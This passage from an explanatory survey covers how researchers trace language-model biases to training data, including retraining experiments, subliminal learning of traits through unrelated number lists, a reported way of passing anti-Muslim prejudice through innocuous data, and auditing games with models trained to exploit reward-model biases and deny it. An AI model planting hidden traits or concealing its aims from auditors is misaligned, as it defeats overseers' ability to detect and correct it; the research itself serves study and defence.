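The answer also depends on how the investigator defines the behaviour. For two of the grammatical patterns, Sindlinger and colleagues got useful results only when they subtracted each training sentence's influence on an incorrect version of the test sentence from its influence on the correct version. The same method suits counterfactual pairs, such as two job applications that are identical except that only one applicant speaks Spanish. If an investigator asks only why a model invited a Spanish-speaking nurse to an interview, the most influential examples may be about nursing. Subtracting their influence on the decision about the other application would cancel out much of what the two applications share.

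Even the difference can be ambiguous. Arcuschin and colleagues' tests suggested that a model was responding to a cultural association with Spanish. If so, an investigator who averaged the effect over several languages would be studying language skills in general instead, and might get a list of training documents that has little to do with the bias.

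## Experiments that change the training data

An influence score predicts what retraining would do, and researchers can check it by altering the data, retraining the model and measuring the bias again. This gives the strongest evidence of a bias's origin because the researchers choose what differs between the models. If two sets of models differ only in one source of text, and their behaviour differs by more than chance would explain, that source caused the difference. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) compares the choice of data to a treatment, with the model's performance as the outcome.

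The computation required for pretraining limits these experiments. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) estimate in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* that pretraining even BERT takes more than 500 GPU-hours (hours on a single training chip). Results can vary with the random seed, so a test might compare three models trained on the suspect data with three trained without it, which would take more than 3,000 GPU-hours. Researchers therefore tend to alter only a late stage of training or work with small models.

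### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, asked whether a model's biases come from pretraining, fine-tuning or chance. They studied cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgment that psychologists have documented in people. In the framing effect, for example, people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two are equivalent.

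The researchers measured 32 biases by asking each question in two versions. To test for anchoring, they asked in one version what share of a budget to allocate, and in the other they first asked whether the share should exceed 74%. The difference between the answers gives a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and a negative score means a bias opposite to the usual human one.

The experiment used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose biases differed after fine-tuning. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a curated set of conversations, and T5's had used Flan, which combines more than 1,000 language tasks. The table shows scores for an excessive preference for guaranteed outcomes and for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

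| Bias | OLMo before fine-tuning | OLMo after | T5 before fine-tuning | T5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for certainty | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Itzhak and colleagues then fine-tuned each base model on each dataset with three random seeds per combination, producing 12 models. To save computation, they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, about the size of Tulu-2. They also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

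Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a general knowledge test did. Averaged over three seeds, the bias scores had a correlation with those of the developers' own fine-tuned versions of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The researchers describe the original patterns as largely preserved, which somewhat overstates the result, since a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation.

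To compare the models, the researchers treated each one's 32 scores as its position in a space with 32 dimensions. They then asked whether models lay closer together when they shared a base model or when they shared fine-tuning data. One measure of this is the silhouette score:

silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

Here a is a model's average distance from the others in its own group, and b is its average distance from those in the other group. The score is near 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap.

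| How the models are grouped | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |
| By fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| By base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By a clustering algorithm | 0.104 | 1.203 | 1.334 |

Grouping by base model worked as well as the clustering algorithm, which searched for the best two groups without information about how the models were made. Grouping by fine-tuning data was barely better than chance on these scores. When the researchers used answers to individual scenarios instead of one score per bias, the fine-tuning data had a statistically significant effect, but the base model had a larger one (0.066 against 0.034). They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned without LoRA.

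Itzhak and colleagues conclude that these biases come mainly from pretraining. The comparison supports this conclusion, although the groups overlap heavily. Models with the same base were only about 11% closer together than models with different bases, and models that shared fine-tuning data were about 4% closer than models that didn't.

The conclusion may not hold elsewhere. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as pretraining text, so the experiment suggests that the biases come from the base model but can't isolate the effect of its pretraining text. Both fine-tuning datasets were broad and meant to make a model generally helpful, and a narrower one might have changed the biases more. The experiment also left out reinforcement learning, the stage at which OpenAI's models learned to mention goblins.

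Both base models showed almost no belief bias before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning also passes the test for an origin, since the bias would be much weaker without it. The researchers propose that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency that fine-tuning brings out. This fits the results from the swapped models, most of which kept the direction of their base model's bias on the two measures where OLMo and T5 had differed. A developer could therefore try to fix such a bias at either stage.

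### Adding partisan text

Researchers can test a suspected cause of bias by adding it to the training data as well as by removing it. In an early example, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. They then measured the models' reactions to the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a questionnaire that scores people from −10 to 10 on economic and social issues.

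Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left, and right-leaning text moved them to the right. Left-leaning Reddit posts had an especially large effect on RoBERTa, moving its social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text by 0.64.

This shows that political text can change a model's apparent opinions, but it doesn't show where RoBERTa's original conservatism came from. The researchers suggest that models like BERT lean conservative because they were trained on older books, while later models were trained mostly on web text. Testing that would require pretraining a model without the books.

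They also fine-tuned the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation. The versions had similar overall accuracy, but their results differed depending on which group the hate speech targeted and which source the misinformation came from.

### Removing and rebalancing sources

Trhlik and colleagues pretrained models from scratch with much less compute by using a corpus of only 100 million words, which includes speech to children, subtitles and Wikipedia. Each experiment took just over 30 GPU-hours. They measured bias by averaging scores from two tests of whether a model assigns higher probability to stereotyped sentences.

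Words for men made up 2.07% of this corpus and words for women 1.03%. To balance them, the researchers added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word, which made the corpus 59% larger. The extra text might affect bias, so they also trained a control model on a corpus with the same number of randomly duplicated sentences. Both additions hurt the model's language ability at first. The swapped sentences clearly reduced bias, while the random duplicates reduced it only a little. Results were similar across four random seeds, which makes this good evidence that the gender imbalance contributed to the bias.

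About 3.4% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing them reduced bias significantly, and more than removing the same number of harmless sentences did. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that toxicity itself drives bias. But when they had a language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely while keeping their meaning, bias fell surprisingly little. They suggest that the rewriting may have introduced the language model's own biases. Another possibility is that the bias came from what the sentences said about people, which a polite version could preserve. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that these sentences caused part of the bias than that their tone did.

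A small model is useful for tracing bias only if larger models respond to data in the same way. The researchers applied several existing methods of reducing bias to their model and to BERT, and found a correlation of 0.981 between the two sets of changes. That figure probably overstates the similarity, because it comes from only a handful of methods and is calculated using the weighting of bias and performance that makes the models agree most. The researchers recommend confirming promising results on larger models.

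Yahia and colleagues got less consistent results from 25 one-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data. Leaving out Reddit brought gender scores closer to neutral on both of their tests but moved race scores in opposite directions. On one test, models trained on either of two text collections alone preferred the stereotyped sentence 60.97% and 61.92% of the time, but a model trained on a mixture of the two unexpectedly preferred it more often, at 63.49%.

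Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality classifier ranked highest raised the stereotype score by 3.70 points for one text collection and lowered it by 1.85 for another. Some of this could be noise, since each recipe had only one model. Among ten smaller models that differed only in their seed, the standard deviation on this test was 1.21 points. If the larger models vary as much, two trained on identical data would differ by more than 3.4 points about one time in 20. The rise of 3.70 is just above 3.4, and the fall of 1.85 is well below it.

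Comparing every data mix with the same baseline model can create a false pattern. Yahia and colleagues found that every model trained without one of the sources scored higher for stereotypes about physical appearance than the model trained on the full collection. It seems unlikely that every source was reducing this bias. The full model may have scored low by chance, which would make all the others look worse. Training several baseline models on the full collection would show whether it did.

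### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Investigators usually decide what to remove by looking for data related to the bias. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a trait can pass from one language model to another through data with no visible connection to the trait, an effect called subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as wolves, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard answers that contain anything other than numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining answers. Finally, they ask the student to name its favourite animal.

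The model in their wolf experiment mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before it was trained on 10,000 lists of numbers, and in up to 50.4% afterward. The effect depended heavily on a standard instruction that began every training example and told the model its name. When the researchers left that instruction out of the test, the figure never exceeded 13.1%.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but less consistently in models with public parameters. Nief and colleagues did not find it in Llama 3.1. In other models, they found that it was strongest when the LoRA adapter had a medium rank (the rank limits how many independent changes the adapter can make) and that it vanished when they trained all the parameters. They concluded that the effect was a fragile by-product of LoRA.

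Other experiments contradict that conclusion. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) found that when they used instructions to give the teacher a preference, it clearly passed to students in only one of four models. When they instead added a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the teacher's internal representations, the preference passed to students in all four, even when they trained all the students' parameters.

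Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced much of the disagreement to training settings. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which controls the size of each update, for adapters of every rank. When the learning rate was chosen to suit each rank, students with the lowest-rank adapters acquired the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest adapter named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its parameters trained. With 500,000 lists, training all the parameters also produced a strong preference for cats. These results are for the learning rate that gave the strongest effect in each setting, so they show what can happen rather than what usually does.

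The trait passes most strongly when teacher and student start from the same model. One explanation is that a model's internal links between words and numbers are partly accidental, so a change that makes "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. A student with the same accidental links can learn to reproduce those numbers by making "owl" more likely. A different model would have different links. However, Feng, Springer and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models.

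Training on a teacher model's output may transfer a topic rather than an opinion about it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) trained student models on numbers generated by teachers that expressed love or hatred of cats. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teacher named cats 42% of the time and students of the cat-hating teacher 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students of an admiring teacher named as their favourite in 65% of answers, compared with 3% for students of a hostile one.

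The model in these experiments also processes images. In 53 of 56 students, training on numbers moved the internal representations of unrelated images towards the teacher's trait, though often only slightly. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports that hidden preferences pass between such models, and that the effect is stronger when the student trains on more of the teacher's data.

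A preference for cats is harmless, but *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) describes passing on a prejudice against Muslims through creative writing or computer code that never mentions Muslims.

A hidden bias doesn't even require a teacher to write the data. In a method called logit-linear selection, which Feng, Springer and colleagues also tested, researchers pick examples from an existing set of preference data. They give each pair of responses a score:

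w = log(P(chosen) / P(rejected)) with the instruction − log(P(chosen) / P(rejected)) without it

Suppose a model is twice as likely to produce the chosen response as the rejected one, but six times as likely when instructed to love owls. The pair's score, w, is then log 6 − log 2, or about 1.1. Training a student model on the highest-scoring pairs can make it mention owls, even though the dataset was assembled for other purposes. A filter that happened to favour such pairs could have the same effect.

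These results limit what investigators can learn by reading training data. Finding nothing about wolves in a list of numbers doesn't rule out the list as the source of a model's preference for wolves. Reading still helps in some cases. Feng, Springer and colleagues cite follow-up studies of a related effect, in which a trait passed between different base models through ordinary written answers. People and language models could often spot faint traces of the trait in those answers.

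When reading the data does not reveal a trait, an investigator can sometimes recover it computationally. Morgulis and Hewitt kept a model's parameters fixed and trained only a steering vector to reproduce the suspect data. The vector closely matched the one they had given the teacher, and when they added it to the model's representations of neutral questions, the model revealed the preference in words. Amjith and colleagues identified the trait of nearly every student from the changes in its parameters, without looking at the data.

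Retraining without the numbers would also show that they were the source, provided the investigator trains the model the way its developer did. In the cat experiment, training all the parameters on 25,800 lists would have shown almost no effect, and the investigator could have wrongly ruled out data that strongly affected a model trained with LoRA. A record of which model generated the data would also help the investigator decide which lists to suspect.

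### Searching for a planted tendency

Researchers plant a tendency in a model and ask others to find it, because they can measure how often investigators are right only when the right answer is known. Arcuschin and colleagues planted tendencies by adding instructions to a prompt, but planting one through training is closer to how real biases arise.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues had four human teams investigate a model with a planted aim. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues describe building such a model by training Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, such as higher scores for film recommendations or needless decimal places. They then trained it to favour responses that exploited these biases and to deny doing so.

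The researchers left five of the biases out of the later training, but the model exploited them anyway, apparently because it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models and had read about these five in the documents. Someone who searched only the later training data would have found no examples of exploiting these five. Investigators looking for a habit's origin may therefore need to search for descriptions of the habit as well as examples.

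After the model had learned to conceal its aim, questioning it did not reveal that aim. A sparse autoencoder was more useful because one of its features became active both when the model exploited the biases and when it processed the invented documents, which links the behaviour to its source. The researchers did not run a new contest, so it is unclear whether an investigator who didn't know the answer would have noticed or understood the feature.

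Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that attempted the challenge Marks and colleagues had given to people. It could talk to the model, search the model's training data by meaning and examine the model's internal features. It found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. Because the investigator tended to fixate on its early ideas, the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

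Searching the training data and examining internal features were both key to solving the challenge. This supports giving auditors access to the data, though the challenge had only one planted aim. Anthropic also developed the investigator on the same challenge it used for testing, so the investigator may succeed less often on other models.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) later built a larger set of tests, *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, in 56 models. Half of the models learned a behaviour from documents describing it and half from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then trained all the models not to admit to the behaviour, using a stronger method for half of each group.

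An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each attempt it could make up to ten guesses, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The success rate was 35.5% with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the most useful extra tool. With that tool, another language model wrote a wide range of opening passages, which the tested model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format.

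Most of the improvement came from models trained on documents, where this tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. The gains were modest for models trained on conversations, and largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. Since fine-tuning usually teaches by example, the lower figures are probably a better guide to how well the tool would find real biases. Real models don't usually have special training to hide a bias, which makes them easier to question, but an unanticipated bias may be much weaker than a planted behaviour.

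Tools that examine the model's internals helped somewhat with the easiest models and little with the others. The investigator sometimes used a tool too little, or saw relevant evidence without drawing the right conclusion.

A similar test exists for reward models, which can pass their biases on to language models. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* describes a method in which a language model proposes biases and repeatedly refines them. The method found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favoured responses with redundant spacing or made-up facts. The researchers also planted biases to check how many the method would find.

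AuditBench measures only discovery. Its investigator had to name the behaviour without access to the training data, and did not have to identify the cause. The training data is public, so other researchers could mix it with ordinary text, ask investigators to find the part responsible for the behaviour, and then retrain the model without the part the investigators choose.
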